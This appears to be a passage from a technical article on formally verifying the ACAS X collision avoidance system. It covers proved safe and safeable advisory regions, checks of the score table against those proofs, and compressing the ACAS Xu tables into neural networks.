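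The delay model also covers periods in which ACAS X gives no advisory. "Clear of conflict" leaves the pilot free to climb or descend, so it cannot prevent an NMAC by itself. Because ACAS X can issue a new advisory every second, the researchers count "clear of conflict" as safe if some advisory issued one second later would still be safe. This is equivalent to adding one second to the pilot's delay.

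### Safeable regions

The safe region is defined for an advisory that the pilot might follow forever. When the researchers presented their first results, the ACAS X engineers replied that this definition was too strict for their purposes. Many of the "unsafe" advisories the researchers had found were mild first advisories, which ACAS X strengthens later if necessary, and the engineers regarded them as false alarms.

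The researchers responded with a weaker condition. An advisory is *safeable* if it is safe or if a later advisory can still make it safe. The safeable region always contains the safe region. To construct it, they needed to know where the ownship might be when the second advisory takes effect, which required an upper limit on the climb as well as a lower one. They assumed limits such as an acceleration of g/2 and a vertical rate of 10,000 feet per minute. Suppose that the first advisory is to climb and the second takes effect after ε seconds. The construction considers two extremes:

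1. On the lowest permitted path, the ownship follows the first advisory as weakly as possible for ε seconds and then the strongest available climb advisory.
2. On the highest permitted path, it follows the first advisory as strongly as possible for ε seconds and then the strongest available descent advisory.

The state is safeable if the intruder is safely below the entire first path or safely above the entire second path. If the strong climb works from the lowest position, it also works from every higher one. Likewise, if the descent works from the highest position, it also works from every lower one.

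The difference can be large. In the example above, suppose ACAS X advises "do not descend" instead of a climb. On the lowest permitted path the ownship stays level, so the advisory is safe only if the intruder is more than 100 feet below. Now suppose ACAS X can advise a climb at 2,500 feet per minute 5 seconds later, and the ownship responds immediately, accelerating at g/4. The ownship then climbs at least 517 feet in the 15 seconds before the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally. "Do not descend" is therefore safeable if the intruder is less than about 417 feet above.

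The researchers proved that there will be no NMAC as long as every advisory is safeable. They acknowledge that they did not prove ACAS X will always find another safeable advisory when the current one expires. If it cannot find one, the test in the program fails and discards the run, so the formula remains true even though the aircraft are no safer. The model of the safeable region also has the pilot respond immediately to each advisory.

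### From three dimensions to two

All these models show a head-on encounter from the side. Real aircraft also meet at other angles, but if neither turns nor changes speed, any encounter can be treated as head-on by viewing it from the ownship. The intruder then moves along a straight horizontal line. The shortest horizontal distance from the ownship to that line, n, is constant throughout the encounter.

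If n is more than 500 feet, the intruder passes outside the NMAC cylinder and no advisory is necessary. Otherwise the vertical plane that contains the intruder's path cuts through the cylinder, and the cut is a rectangle that extends

√(500² − n²) feet

to each side of its center. For a path that passes 300 feet to one side, this is 400 feet. The encounter is then equivalent to a head-on encounter with a cylinder of radius 400 feet, and because the proofs treat the radius as a symbol, they apply without any change. The researchers had the theorem prover check this equivalence as well.

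### What the proofs assume

The proofs from 2015 and 2016 apply to encounters that meet these conditions:

- The system knows the positions and velocities of both aircraft exactly.
- The intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed and a constant vertical rate.
- The ownship does not turn or change its horizontal speed.
- The pilot starts to comply within the assumed delay, accelerates at b or more and continues to comply until another advisory replaces the present one.
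- There is only one intruder.

Jeannin and colleagues defend the straight-line assumption by noting that most aircraft fly straight most of the time, so ACAS X should at least be able to handle such encounters. That is a reasonable minimum requirement, but unexpected maneuvers are an important part of the risk. The theorem does not apply to the Überlingen collision for either aircraft, because neither crew met the fourth condition and each crew faced an aircraft that was changing its vertical rate.

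The same conditions exclude an intruder that responds to advisories from its own TCAS or ACAS X, even when the two systems coordinate. The researchers note that their assumptions weaken the guarantee. In 2016 they planned to add curved paths, intruder accelerations and sensor errors.

Another limit is that the researchers proved membership in a safe or safeable region *sufficient*, but not *necessary*, to prevent an NMAC under the assumptions. An advisory outside its region is not always dangerous. In one of their examples, the aircraft are already moving apart and the intruder is well above the ownship, exactly over the edge of the cylinder. No climb advisory meets the conditions, though only an infinite acceleration could cause an NMAC.

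The safeable region excludes some situations that ACAS X could resolve, because it requires a single choice, made when the first advisory is issued, that works for every permitted path. In some encounters, ACAS X can wait to see where the ownship ends up, then resolve the encounter with a descent if it is low or a climb if it is high. When the researchers compared the table with the regions, a match was therefore a stronger finding than a mismatch, which was a reason to look more closely at the advisory.

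### An intruder that maneuvers

The most restrictive assumption is that the intruder never changes course. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) relaxed it by modeling the encounter as a game between two players. The ownship tries to prevent an NMAC, and the intruder may do anything within set limits, including what is worst for the ownship. Real intruders don't try to collide, but a confused pilot may make the worst move by accident, and a strategy that prevents an NMAC with a hostile intruder also prevents one in that case.

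The language for this is *differential game logic*, which adds one operator to the hybrid programs above. A small "d" after part of a program gives the choices in that part to the ownship. The proof needs to find only one option that works for each of the ownship's choices, but it must cover every possibility for all other choices. The formula p → [α]q now means that if p holds at the start, the ownship has a strategy for choosing its accelerations that keeps q true whatever the intruder does.

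The researchers had the opposing player choose the advisory, so the result holds for every advisory in the safe region. If the ownship chose it, the proof would show only that some advisory in the region works. They also made the ownship choose its acceleration before the intruder does, because ACAS X tracks the intruder's position and velocity but not its acceleration.

The basic strategy against an intruder that can accelerate vertically at up to k is for the ownship to add k to the acceleration it would otherwise use. Even if the intruder accelerates in the same direction, the vertical rate between them still changes by at least g/4. The safe region has the same formula as before because it depends only on the relative motion. For horizontal maneuvers, the intruder can change the closing speed at any time to any value between zero and a fixed maximum. A state is in the safe region only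 if the worst path clears the intruder at every speed in that range.

Cleaveland and colleagues proved seven theorems in KeYmaera X. The table gives the number of proof steps they wrote for each and the time the computer took to check it:

| Intruder's freedom | Advisory safe forever | Advisory safe for a limited time | Advisory safeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 163 steps, 18 s | 540 steps, 112 s | 3,402 steps, 1,786 s |
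| Vertical acceleration | 196 steps, 35 s | 724 steps, 319 s | 2,782 steps, 1,404 s |
| Closing speed | 242 steps, 35 s | no proof | no proof |

The theorems in the last column also narrow the gap in the earlier safeable result, because the definition of the region now requires that a safe follow-up advisory exists when the time runs out. However, that advisory can have any vertical rate, so it need not be one that ACAS X can issue.

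The game greatly extends what the intruder may do, but it gives the ownship a weaker guarantee. In the 2016 theorems, *every* way of complying with a safe advisory prevents an NMAC, whereas the 2022 theorems guarantee only that *at least one* way of flying does, and the pilot has to find it. A pilot could not follow some of the strategies in the proofs. When the advisory has to be safe forever and the intruder can accelerate vertically, the ownship keeps accelerating at k after reaching the advised rate, in case the intruder is doing the same. The model limits the ownship's acceleration but not its vertical rate. If k is g/8 and the intruder flies level, an ownship that starts in level flight and is advised to climb at 1,500 feet per minute will be climbing at about 5,800 feet per minute or more after 20 seconds.

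The safeable model avoids this runaway climb by assuming that the ownship immediately detects and corrects a relative vertical rate outside the advised range. Unlike the 2015 model, none of the seven models includes a delay in the pilot's response. All seven still assume a single intruder and exact knowledge of the relative positions and velocities.

The proofs also place tight limits on how the intruder can move. The safeable theorem requires the ownship's maximum acceleration under an advisory to exceed its minimum by more than 2k. With the usual values of g/2 and g/4, the intruder's acceleration limit k must be less than g/8. An intruder following its own advisory accelerates at g/4, twice that limit, although coordination would normally send it in the other direction. Some limit is unavoidable because no strategy can guarantee escape from a more maneuverable aircraft that is trying to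 collide. In the horizontal model, the intruder also cannot turn around and chase the ownship, and a turn affects only the closing speed. Cleaveland and colleagues left combining horizontal maneuvers with safeable advisories for future work.

### Safe regions for turns

ACAS Xu can advise turns, which the vertical regions don't cover. In *Formal Verification of Collision Avoidance for Turning Maneuvers in UAVs* (2019), Adler and Jeannin took a first step toward horizontal regions by considering left and right turns at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second by an unmanned aircraft at constant altitude.

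In the model, the ownship flies at constant speed along a circular arc, turns through a fixed angle of less than 90 degrees and then continues straight. A circular buffer moves with it, and the safe region is everything the buffer never touches. During the turn, the buffer sweeps out a curved band. If R is the radius of the turn and the buffer has a radius of 500 feet, an obstacle beside the arc is safe if its distance from the center of the turn is less than R − 500 or more than R + 500 feet. At a speed of 200 feet per second and a turn rate of 3 degrees per second, R is about 3,820 feet, so the band extends from 3,320 to 4,320 feet from the center. After the turn, the band continues as a straight strip 1,000 feet wide.

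The researchers again wrote an implicit and an explicit form. To avoid sines and cosines in the theorem prover, they treated the sine and cosine of the turn angle as two extra variables, each with its own differential equation. They proved in KeYmaera X that the implicit region is safe. They had a geometric argument that it is equivalent to the explicit form, but were still working on the machine-checked proof.

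The model has a severe limitation: it assumes the intruder does not move, like a tower or a hovering drone. For the vertical regions, the researchers could subtract the intruder's constant velocity and treat it as stationary, since the worst path remains a parabola and a straight line. That does not work for turns, because a turning aircraft's path relative to a moving intruder is no longer a circular arc. The model also assumes that the turn begins immediately and follows the arc exactly.

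ACAS Xu advises a rate of turn, such as "left at 1.5 degrees per second", without saying when the turn should end, but Adler and Jeannin need the final angle to define their region. They proposed a horizontal safeable region for an ownship that follows an uncertain path for a limited time and then turns as sharply as possible in either direction. This region would need no fixed final angle and would allow for a late or inexact response, but they still assumed a stationary obstacle.

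## Checking the score table against the proved conditions

In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for ACAS X* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues first checked advisories from a small part of the ACAS X score table against the safe regions. They used run 12, the July 2014 version, and tested 4,461,600 head-on situations with no earlier advisory and a pilot who responds immediately. The table's advisory failed the check in 44,306 of them, about 1 percent. In 11,524 of these cases no advisory would have passed, and in the other 32,782 a different one would have. The researchers then tested every cut-point of run 13.

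### From a theorem to an arithmetic test

A cut-point specifies where two aircraft are and how they are moving. They could continue from there in infinitely many ways, but the theorem already covers every continuation that meets its assumptions. The computer therefore doesn't have to simulate any flights. For each cut-point, it takes five steps:

1. It looks up the scores and selects the best advisory.
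2. It translates the advisory into a direction and a vertical rate. "Do not climb", for example, becomes "at most 0 feet per minute".
3. It converts the encounter into an equivalent head-on one.
4. It inserts the numbers into the explicit inequalities for the safe region.
5. If the advisory fails, it tests the other advisories in the same way.

If the table's advisory passes, the point is safe. If it fails but another advisory would pass, the point is a *counterexample*. If no advisory passes, the point is *unresolvable*.

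Run 13 has seven variables:

| Variable | Range | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | −8,000 to 8,000 ft | 45 |
| Ownship's vertical rate | −10,000 to 10,000 ft/min | 25 |
| Intruder's vertical rate | the same | 25 |
| Previous advisory, and whether the pilot is following it | discrete | 33 |
| Horizontal distance | 0 to 200,000 ft | 101 |
| Relative horizontal speed | 0 to 2,500 ft/s | 187 |
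| Direction of the relative motion | 0 to 180°, every 5° | 37 |

The fourth variable has 33 values because each of the 16 advisories appears twice, with and without the pilot's compliance, and "none" adds one more. The number of cut-points is

45 × 25 × 25 × 33 × 101 × 187 × 37 = 648,591,384,375

The two sub-tables of run 13 allow 41 times as many combinations, about 27 trillion. The factor of 41 apparently comes from the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation, a separate variable in the second sub-table. ACAS X estimates this time from the distance, speed and direction, so the researchers did not have to vary it.

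### The first full comparison

In 2015, Jeannin and colleagues tested all the cut-points under two assumptions about the pilot. In one, the pilot responded immediately. In the other, the pilot took 3 seconds to respond and could accelerate at up to g/3 in the wrong direction during that time.

| Pilot's response | Counterexamples | Safe or unresolvable points |
|---|---|---|
| After 3 seconds | 15.16 billion (2.3%) | 633.43 billion (97.7%) |
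| Immediate | 15.64 billion (2.4%) | 632.95 billion (97.6%) |

At 97.7 percent of the points, either the table's advisory meets the conditions or no advisory does. The figure includes the unresolvable points, where no advisory meets the conditions and an NMAC may be unavoidable, so it is not the percentage of the table that is safe.

The comparison counts every cut-point once, so an ownship climbing at 10,000 feet per minute has the same weight as one in level flight. The 2.3 percent therefore does not mean that ACAS X gives bad advice in 2.3 percent of encounters.

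### Sixteen assumptions about the pilot

For their 2016 article, Jeannin and colleagues repeated the comparison with 16 combinations of four response delays and four limits on how hard the pilot may accelerate before complying. They also added the test for safeable advisories, which a later advisory can still correct. The computation took about eight days on 480 processor cores. The table below gives the results for the lowest and highest acceleration limits.

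| Test and acceleration limit | Result | 0 s delay | 1 s | 3 s | 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, almost zero | Counterexamples (billions) | 15.38 | 15.05 | 14.85 | 14.79 |
| | Unresolvable (billions) | 10.42 | 10.64 | 10.84 | 10.96 |
| Safe, g/2 | Counterexamples (billions) | 15.45 | 15.01 | 15.18 | 15.33 |
| | Unresolvable (billions) | 10.42 | 11.04 | 12.13 | 13.46 |
| Safeable, almost zero | Counterexamples (millions) | 266 | 100 | 39 | 32 |
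| Safeable, g/2 | Counterexamples (millions) | 399 | 164 | 669 | 899 |

The researchers ran the safe test only on the points with "clear of conflict" as the previous advisory, about 196 billion. This total corresponds to ten of the advisory variable's 33 values, and the article does not explain which ten. The roughly 15 billion counterexamples are therefore nearly 8 percent of the points examined, not 2.3 percent as in 2015. The safeable test covered all 648.6 billion points, and between 0.005 and 0.14 percent of them were counterexamples.

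The 2016 figures also count the safe points and the unresolvable ones separately. With a 3-second delay and a limit of g/3, as in 2015, there were 14.95 billion counterexamples and 11.59 billion unresolvable points. The advisory passed at the remaining points, about 170 billion, or 86 to 87 percent of the total.

A longer pilot delay often lowers the number of counterexamples, even though it should make an encounter more dangerous. This is largely because a point counts as a counterexample only if some other advisory would pass, and fewer advisories pass with a longer delay. In the first two rows of the table, going from no delay to 5 seconds removes 0.59 billion counterexamples and adds 0.54 billion unresolvable points. With a limit of g/2, the same change removes 0.12 billion counterexamples but adds 3.04 billion unresolvable points, so 2.9 billion more points have no guarantee.

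Jeannin and colleagues give this explanation for the safeable test. For the safe test, they say instead that the table tends to give mild first advisories. That explains why there are so many counterexamples, but not why there are fewer when the pilot is slower.

### A "do not climb" advisory that causes an NMAC

One counterexample is simple enough to check by hand. The intruder is 4,000 feet away and closing head-on at 200 feet per second. It is 600 feet above the ownship and descending at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second), while the ownship is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute (33 feet per second). ACAS X advises "do not climb".

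The aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally from 17.5 seconds (3,500 ÷ 200) to 22.5 seconds (4,500 ÷ 200). If the ownship's pilot ignores the advisory, the ownship will have climbed 33 × 17.5 = 578 feet by the start of this period. If the pilot obeys immediately and slows the climb at g/4, the ownship levels off after about 4 seconds, having climbed 33² ÷ (2 × 8.04) = 68 feet. The altitudes in the table are relative to the ownship's starting altitude.

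| Time | Intruder | Ownship if it continues | Separation | Ownship if it obeys | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5 s | 163 ft | 578 ft | 415 ft | 68 ft | 95 ft |
| 20 s | 100 ft | 660 ft | 560 ft | 68 ft | 32 ft |
| 22.5 s | 38 ft | 743 ft | 705 ft | 68 ft | 30 ft |

Continuing is safe because the ownship passes well above the intruder. Obeying leads to an NMAC that lasts the full 5 seconds, unless ACAS X corrects the advisory in time. This is a counterexample because a safe alternative exists. If the advisory were "climb at 1,500 feet per minute", even a pilot who flew at exactly that rate would be 275 feet above the intruder after 17.5 seconds.

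Jeannin and colleagues had already found the same case in run 12. In a similar case from 2015, with both aircraft moving vertically at 3,000 feet per minute, they traced the advice mainly to inaccurate estimates of when the aircraft would meet horizontally. Such an error could matter because, by the arithmetic above, "do not climb" would be good advice if the aircraft met after 10 seconds. Continuing would bring them within 20 feet vertically, while leveling off would keep them about 280 feet apart.

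The developers responded to the 2015 case by working on the timing estimates. They had independently found the behavior in the hand-checked case through simulation and were correcting it in a later version, so in that case the proofs confirmed a known fault.

### Harmless and harmful counterexamples

Many counterexamples are harmless because ACAS X makes a new decision every second. In one from 2015, the intruder is only 150 feet away horizontally but 1,000 feet above, descending at 3,000 feet per minute and closing at 20 feet per second. The ownship is level, and ACAS X gives no advisory. In the worst case, the ownship starts to climb, receives "descend at 1,500 feet per minute" a second later and follows that same advisory from then on. The intruder catches up from above and causes an NMAC about 32 seconds after the start, with the aircraft 99.84 feet apart vertically and 484 feet apart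 horizontally. Both distances are barely inside the NMAC limits, and ACAS X would have had about 30 more chances to strengthen the descent.

The researchers simulated the full system on many of the counterexamples to the safe test, and it resolved many of them with later advisories. Other counterexamples depend on the assumption that aircraft keep their vertical rates, but an aircraft that is climbing or descending fast may be more likely to level off.

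Counterexamples to the safeable condition deserve more attention because the test already allows for a correction. In one, the ownship is descending at 2,000 feet per minute and the intruder, 300 feet above it, is descending at 3,000. They are 1,500 feet apart horizontally and closing at only 90 feet per second. ACAS X advises the ownship to maintain its descent, which the pilot does after 5 seconds, and a second advisory can take effect after 7. By then, even the strongest descent available, 2,500 feet per minute, would let the intruder come within about 75 feet vertically before the aircraft separate horizontally. It is also too late to reverse to a climb. A first advisory of "do not descend" or "climb" would have been safeable.

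Slow encounters like this one turned out to be a systematic weakness. In *Formally Verified Safe Vertical Maneuvers for Non-deterministic, Accelerating Aircraft Dynamics* (2017), Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues developed conditions that also cover vertically accelerating intruders. They belonged to the team that the FAA program had relied on for independent verification since 2013. The new conditions let them test encounters in which both aircraft have ACAS X and coordinate their advisories.

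Kouskoulas and colleagues examined 589,560 points in a prototype and found 29,295 safeable counterexamples. They then simulated these with the full system, with aircraft that did not accelerate on their own. In that simulation, 3,301 ended in an NMAC and the other 89 percent or so were harmless. All the harmful ones had closing speeds between 10 and 200 feet per second. At 100 feet per second, an intruder can take 10 seconds to cross the NMAC cylinder, and they concluded that the system's assumptions about how long aircraft stay close were flawed. The designers of the early model had run into a related problem, because their calculation originally stopped when the aircraft came within 500 feet.

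In 2017, the developers were addressing the flaw for the final version. Eurocontrol's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) covers a later version, which still gave no advisory in some very close encounters where the aircraft converged very slowly. Eurocontrol found in simulations that this did not reduce safety. But the simulated encounters represented typical European traffic, so the result does not show whether the specific faults from 2017 are gone.

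The verification team had hoped to prove that ACAS X gives safe advice whenever such advice exists. But there were many counterexamples, and some were going to remain, so the team turned instead to proving safety for parts of the table and describing the compromises in the rest.

### What the comparison leaves out

Almost every real encounter falls between the cut-points. Beyond 1,000 feet, for example, the grid has distances only every 500 feet, which an intruder closing at 200 feet per second takes 2.5 seconds to cross. ACAS X interpolates the scores there, and the interpolated scores can favor an advisory that is not the best at any surrounding cut-point. Suppose three advisories have these costs:

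| Advisory | Cost at one cut-point | Cost at the next | Interpolated cost halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Descend | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Level off | 4 | 4 | **4** |

The comparison would test "climb" at the first point and "descend" at the second. Halfway between them, the system would choose "level off", which the comparison would not have tested at either point. With six continuous variables, each cell of the grid has 64 corners instead of two, so the pattern of advisories inside it can be much more complicated.

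If all the corners of a cell have the same advisory, that advisory is also the best everywhere inside the cell, and Jeannin and colleagues consider checking the corners sufficient. For the other cells, they proposed looking for any advisory that is the best somewhere in the cell and unsafe somewhere in the cell. If there is none, the cell is safe. Otherwise, the cell may still be safe, because the advisory might not be the best where it is unsafe, so the computer would divide the cell into smaller ones and try again. Because guarantees between the cut-points were still missing, the 2016 article calls the comparison a thorough test of the table rather than a verification. In 2017, Kouskoulas and colleagues still listed those guarantees as work to be done.

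The comparison also omits the online scores, which adjust the table's scores for terrain, coordination and additional intruders. Including them would have made the computation several orders of magnitude larger. An online score could correct a bad advisory from the table or override a good one, so a result about the table may not apply to the complete system.

The comparison assumes that ACAS X is given the exact state of both aircraft. In flight, as Katz and colleagues note, it works with a weighted set of possible states, so it may select a different advisory.

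### Building the safe regions into ACAS X

In 2015, Jeannin and colleagues were discussing three proposals with the developers for using the safe regions in the system itself:

1. The optimization could assign a prohibitive cost to any advisory outside its safe region.
2. A separate component could check the final advisory in flight and replace it if it is outside its region.
3. A new online score could discourage advisories outside their regions.

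The first would let the optimizer plan around the regions, but someone would have to choose the size of the penalty. The second offers the strongest guarantee as long as the model's assumptions hold, but it adds a component to the system. The third uses machinery ACAS X already has, but the new score might interact unexpectedly with the existing ones.

In May 2016, a team built and tested the third option with run 14. *Provably Safe Controller Synthesis Using Safety Proofs as Building Blocks*, by Kouskoulas, Schmidt and colleagues, describes a *safety controller* with seven plans, each consisting of one or two advisories. The controller does not interfere as long as at least one plan would still prevent an NMAC if ACAS X started it at the next decision. Otherwise it favors a plan that would prevent an NMAC if started now. If no plan is certain to work, it favors the one with the greatest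 vertical separation in the worst case. It can therefore still recommend a plan at unresolvable points, where a test that only passes or fails advisories is no help.

The team simulated 12,109 encounters that passed through points where run 14 gave dangerous advice although safe advice existed. When the sensor errors stayed within the limits assumed in the proofs, the controller prevented every NMAC. With the errors of the actual tracking software, NMACs occurred in about 90 percent of the encounters without the controller and about 45 percent with it. These errors were so large that in one encounter the estimated horizontal distance jumped between 50 and 800 feet. The software calculated this distance from the direct distance and the altitude difference, which is unreliable when one aircraft is almost above the other. For example, if the altitude difference is 990 feet, a direct distance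 of 1,000 feet means a horizontal distance of 141 feet, but a direct distance of 1,050 feet means 350.

In 500,000 encounters from the Lincoln Laboratory encounter model, the controller made much less difference, reducing NMACs from 1.69 to 1.63 per 10,000 encounters (3.6 percent). If the two estimates are independent, the difference is less than two standard deviations, so it could be due to chance. The dangerous points are evidently rare in that model. They may be just as rare in real traffic, or the model may underrepresent them because it is based on ordinary flights, few of which were close to a collision.

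Kouskoulas and colleagues conclude that the controller would need more development and evaluation before use, and they do not report that the FAA adopted it. Their work did lead the ACAS X developers to make the tracking software more stable in later versions.

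## Replacing the table with neural networks

The ACAS Xa tables fit into an aircraft's computer after simple compression. The table of turning advisories for ACAS Xu was much larger, so researchers tried to replace it with *neural networks*, mathematical functions with many numbers that a computer adjusts to fit data.

### A table too large for avionics

The turning logic needs a larger table than the vertical logic because it has more variables. Its seven variables are the intruder's distance, bearing and relative heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time τ until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that the optimization produced hundreds of gigabytes of data. The developers shrank the table by a factor of 180, to 120 million points, by removing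 grid points where the scores vary smoothly. Each remaining point had scores for five advisories (clear of conflict, and left or right turns at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second), so the table still had 600 million numbers and took up more than 2 gigabytes. The researchers estimated that older avionics could handle up to about 120 megabytes. Newer computers have enough memory, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive.

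For ACAS Xa, the developers had used block compression, which uses the fact that many states have identical scores. They had also halved the precision of the numbers without noticeable harm. Julian, Lopez and colleagues tried a method called origami for ACAS Xu in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2016). It splits the table into 25 smaller ones, one for each pair of previous and new advisories, and merges those that are nearly alike. It also uses symmetry, since turning left from an intruder on the right mirrors turning right from an intruder on the left. But the system gave more unnecessary alerts as the method ignored more differences. The 2018 paper concludes that origami could not shrink the table enough without harming performance.

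A *decision tree* asks a series of questions, such as whether the distance is below 5,000 feet, and ends at a stored average score. This worked better than the other standard methods but much worse than a neural network:

| Representation | Storage | Typical score error | Grid points where the advisory changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score table | Over 2 GB | 0 | 0 |
| Decision tree | Up to 100 MB | Over 3.0 | Over 6% |
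| One large neural network | 2.4 MB | 0.92 | 2.0% |

### What the network calculates

The large network takes the seven variables as inputs and calculates five scores, one per advisory. Between inputs and outputs are six *hidden layers* of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its own weights, adds a constant and replaces a negative result with zero:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

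This is a *rectified linear unit* (ReLU). The network has about 600,000 weights and constants, one for every thousand numbers in the table. The weights and constants start out random. Each training step compares the network's scores with the table's and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Repeating this many times took four days on four graphics processors. The researchers trained and tested the network on the same table because they wanted it to reproduce known numbers rather than predict new ones.

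Julian and colleagues describe the table as containing scores, where the highest is best. The early optimization model used costs, where the lowest is best. The two are equivalent because a score is a cost with its sign reversed. The networks that most other researchers study follow the cost convention, as Guy Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) point out in *Reluplex*. A program that selected these networks' highest output would give the worst advisory.

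### Why a small error can change the advisory

The best two advisories often have nearly equal scores, so a small error can reverse their order. Suppose the table gives a weak left turn a cost of 10.0 and a weak right turn a cost of 10.4, and two networks approximate these numbers:

| | Weak left | Weak right | Error in each | Advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score table | 10.0 | 10.4 | – | Left |
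| Network A | 10.3 | 10.1 | 0.3 | **Right** |
| Network B | 9.0 | 11.4 | 1.0 | Left |

Network A has the lower average squared error (0.09 against 1.0) but turns the aircraft the other way. Ordinary training minimizes this error, so it would favor network A.

Julian and colleagues therefore used an *asymmetric loss*, which penalizes an error more heavily if it makes the best advisory look worse or another advisory look better. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, give a later version of the formula. For two advisories and an error of size e, it is

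penalty = e², if the error favors the correct choice

penalty = 40 × (e² + e), if it favors the wrong choice

Network A now has a penalty of 40 × (0.09 + 0.3) = 15.6 for each advisory, and network B has a penalty of 1, so training moves toward B. With more advisories, the formula gives extra weight to errors in the best one, because only one advisory is the best. In the 2018 tests, networks trained with ordinary squared error kept 72 to 74 percent of the table's turning advisories, and those trained with the asymmetric loss kept 90 to 94 percent.

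The asymmetric loss can also widen the gap between the costs of two advisories. In the example, the gap is 0.4 in the table but 2.4 in network B. If ACAS Xu added an online cost of 1 to the left turn, the table's choice would change to the right turn, but network B's would not. Julian and colleagues had this problem with an online cost that keeps the system from ending a strong turn too early. They solved it by adding the online costs to the table before determining which advisory the loss should favor.

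### Splitting the network into 45

The large network was about 50 times slower than the table. One calculation took 0.6 milliseconds on a modern computer, but avionics are slower, and ACAS Xu may have to consider 30 intruders, each with several possible positions, within one second. To speed up the network, the researchers first tried deleting its least important connections. Removing 60 percent of the connections doubled the errors and would not have saved enough time.

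They then divided the table by nine values of τ and the five possible previous advisories, and trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network takes the other five variables as inputs. It has six hidden layers of 45 units and about 11,000 weights and constants. Only one network runs for each state, so the calculation takes 3 percent less time than looking up the table. The networks examined in *Reluplex* have 50 units per layer, and all 45 together take up less than 3 MB.

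The first set of 45 networks performed worse than the table in 10 million simulated encounters. One cause was a penalty in the table that discourages the system from ending an advisory while the aircraft are still on course to pass within 4,000 feet of each other. This penalty makes the cost of "clear of conflict" jump from about zero to 15 or more between neighboring states. The networks are continuous functions, so they reproduce the jump poorly, and trying to fit it also makes their scores less accurate elsewhere. The researchers removed the penalty from the training data and added it to the network's output with a formula. The last row of the next table also includes the correction for online costs.

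| Representation | NMACs per 10,000 encounters | Alerts | Reversals | Split advisories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score table | 1.47 | 67.1% | 2.70% | 9.69% |
| 45 networks, first attempt | 1.85 | 56.7% | 4.75% | 7.01% |
| With the penalty added afterward | 1.56 | 61.0% | 4.35% | 7.54% |
| Also trained with online costs | 1.45 | 65.1% | 3.14% | 8.01% |

Julian and colleagues conclude that the final networks outperform the table on everything except reversals, but it would be more accurate to call the two equal on safety. If all encounters counted equally, there were 1,472 NMACs with the table and 1,451 with the networks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The increase of about 25 percent in the first attempt is far too large to be due to chance.

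The networks can do better than the table in individual encounters. This table uses the scores at the nearest grid point without interpolating, whereas a network's scores change smoothly. In one simulated encounter, the network alerted seven seconds earlier than the table and prevented a near midair collision that occurred with the table.

### Agreement when a turn is needed

At most grid points the correct output is "clear of conflict" (no advisory), so a network can be accurate on average and still make many errors at the other points. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) compared five of the 45 networks with ACAS Xu tables in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*. The networks agreed with the tables at 92 to 99 percent of the points where the tables give no advisory, but at only 57 to 70 percent of those where they advise a turn.

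These figures probably overstate the error caused by compression. The tables in the comparison have about 449 million points, nearly four times as many as the table in the 2018 paper, so they apparently belong to a different version of ACAS Xu. Some of the disagreement may come from the developers' changes to the advisories. The networks are still poor predictors of what the newer tables advise.

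### Whether any aircraft uses the networks

No public standard or developers' document shows that any ACAS X system in service uses these networks. The standardized ACAS Xu uses lookup tables. EUROCAE, the European standards body for aviation equipment, published the standard in 2020 as *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu*. Its algorithm volume refers readers to another document for the process of "optimizing the lookup tables". Stroeve and Kroon ran the software supplied with the standard and report in *Including intent in detect-and-avoid systems for remotely piloted aircraft systems* (2025) that its tables total 5 GB. For ACAS X more generally, an expert quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation described a table that is "pre-encoded and loaded into the avionics".

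The standard lets manufacturers choose their own hardware and programming language, as long as the system produces the intended output. A manufacturer could therefore try to compress the tables with a neural network, but a network that changes even 2 percent of the advisories would be hard to justify.

### HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS

Some ACAS X systems were still in development and not publicly available, so Julian and Kochenderfer built two open systems for research. These "notional" systems, as the researchers call them, imitate early versions of ACAS Xu and Xa. HorizontalCAS advises turns, and VerticalCAS advises climbs and descents. Both come with a complete MDP, a score table and trained networks, so anyone can repeat the experiments.

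HorizontalCAS has 40 networks, one for each combination of eight values of τ and five previous advisories. They reduce storage from 40.6 MB to 442 kilobytes (KB) and match the table's advisory 97.9 percent of the time. VerticalCAS has nine networks, one per previous advisory, which reduce storage from 1.22 GB to 103 KB and match the table's advisory 94.9 percent of the time.

The VerticalCAS networks are about 12,000 times smaller than the full table, but they replace only part of it. The table covers 39 vertical rates for the intruder, while the networks assume that the intruder flies level. The part of the table for a level intruder would take up about 31 MB, which is about 300 times the size of the networks.

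Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, compared the two research systems with the published standards:

| Feature | Research systems | ACAS Xa and Xu standards |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft speeds (for turns) | One fixed speed per aircraft, about 200 ft/s (118 knots) | 0 to 600 knots |
| Turn advisories | Four fixed left and right turns | Turns toward a target direction |
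| Turns and vertical advisories | In separate systems | Combined in Xu |
| Vertical rates | Up to 6,000 ft/min | Up to 10,000 ft/min |
| Memory of the previous advisory | One number | Also records details such as altitude crossing and coordination |

At a similar grid spacing, covering the full range of ACAS Xu would take an estimated 1.2 billion or so states for each part of the table that now has 53,792. A result about HorizontalCAS or VerticalCAS can demonstrate a method, but it is not evidence about how the real systems behave.

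### Storing the network's mistakes

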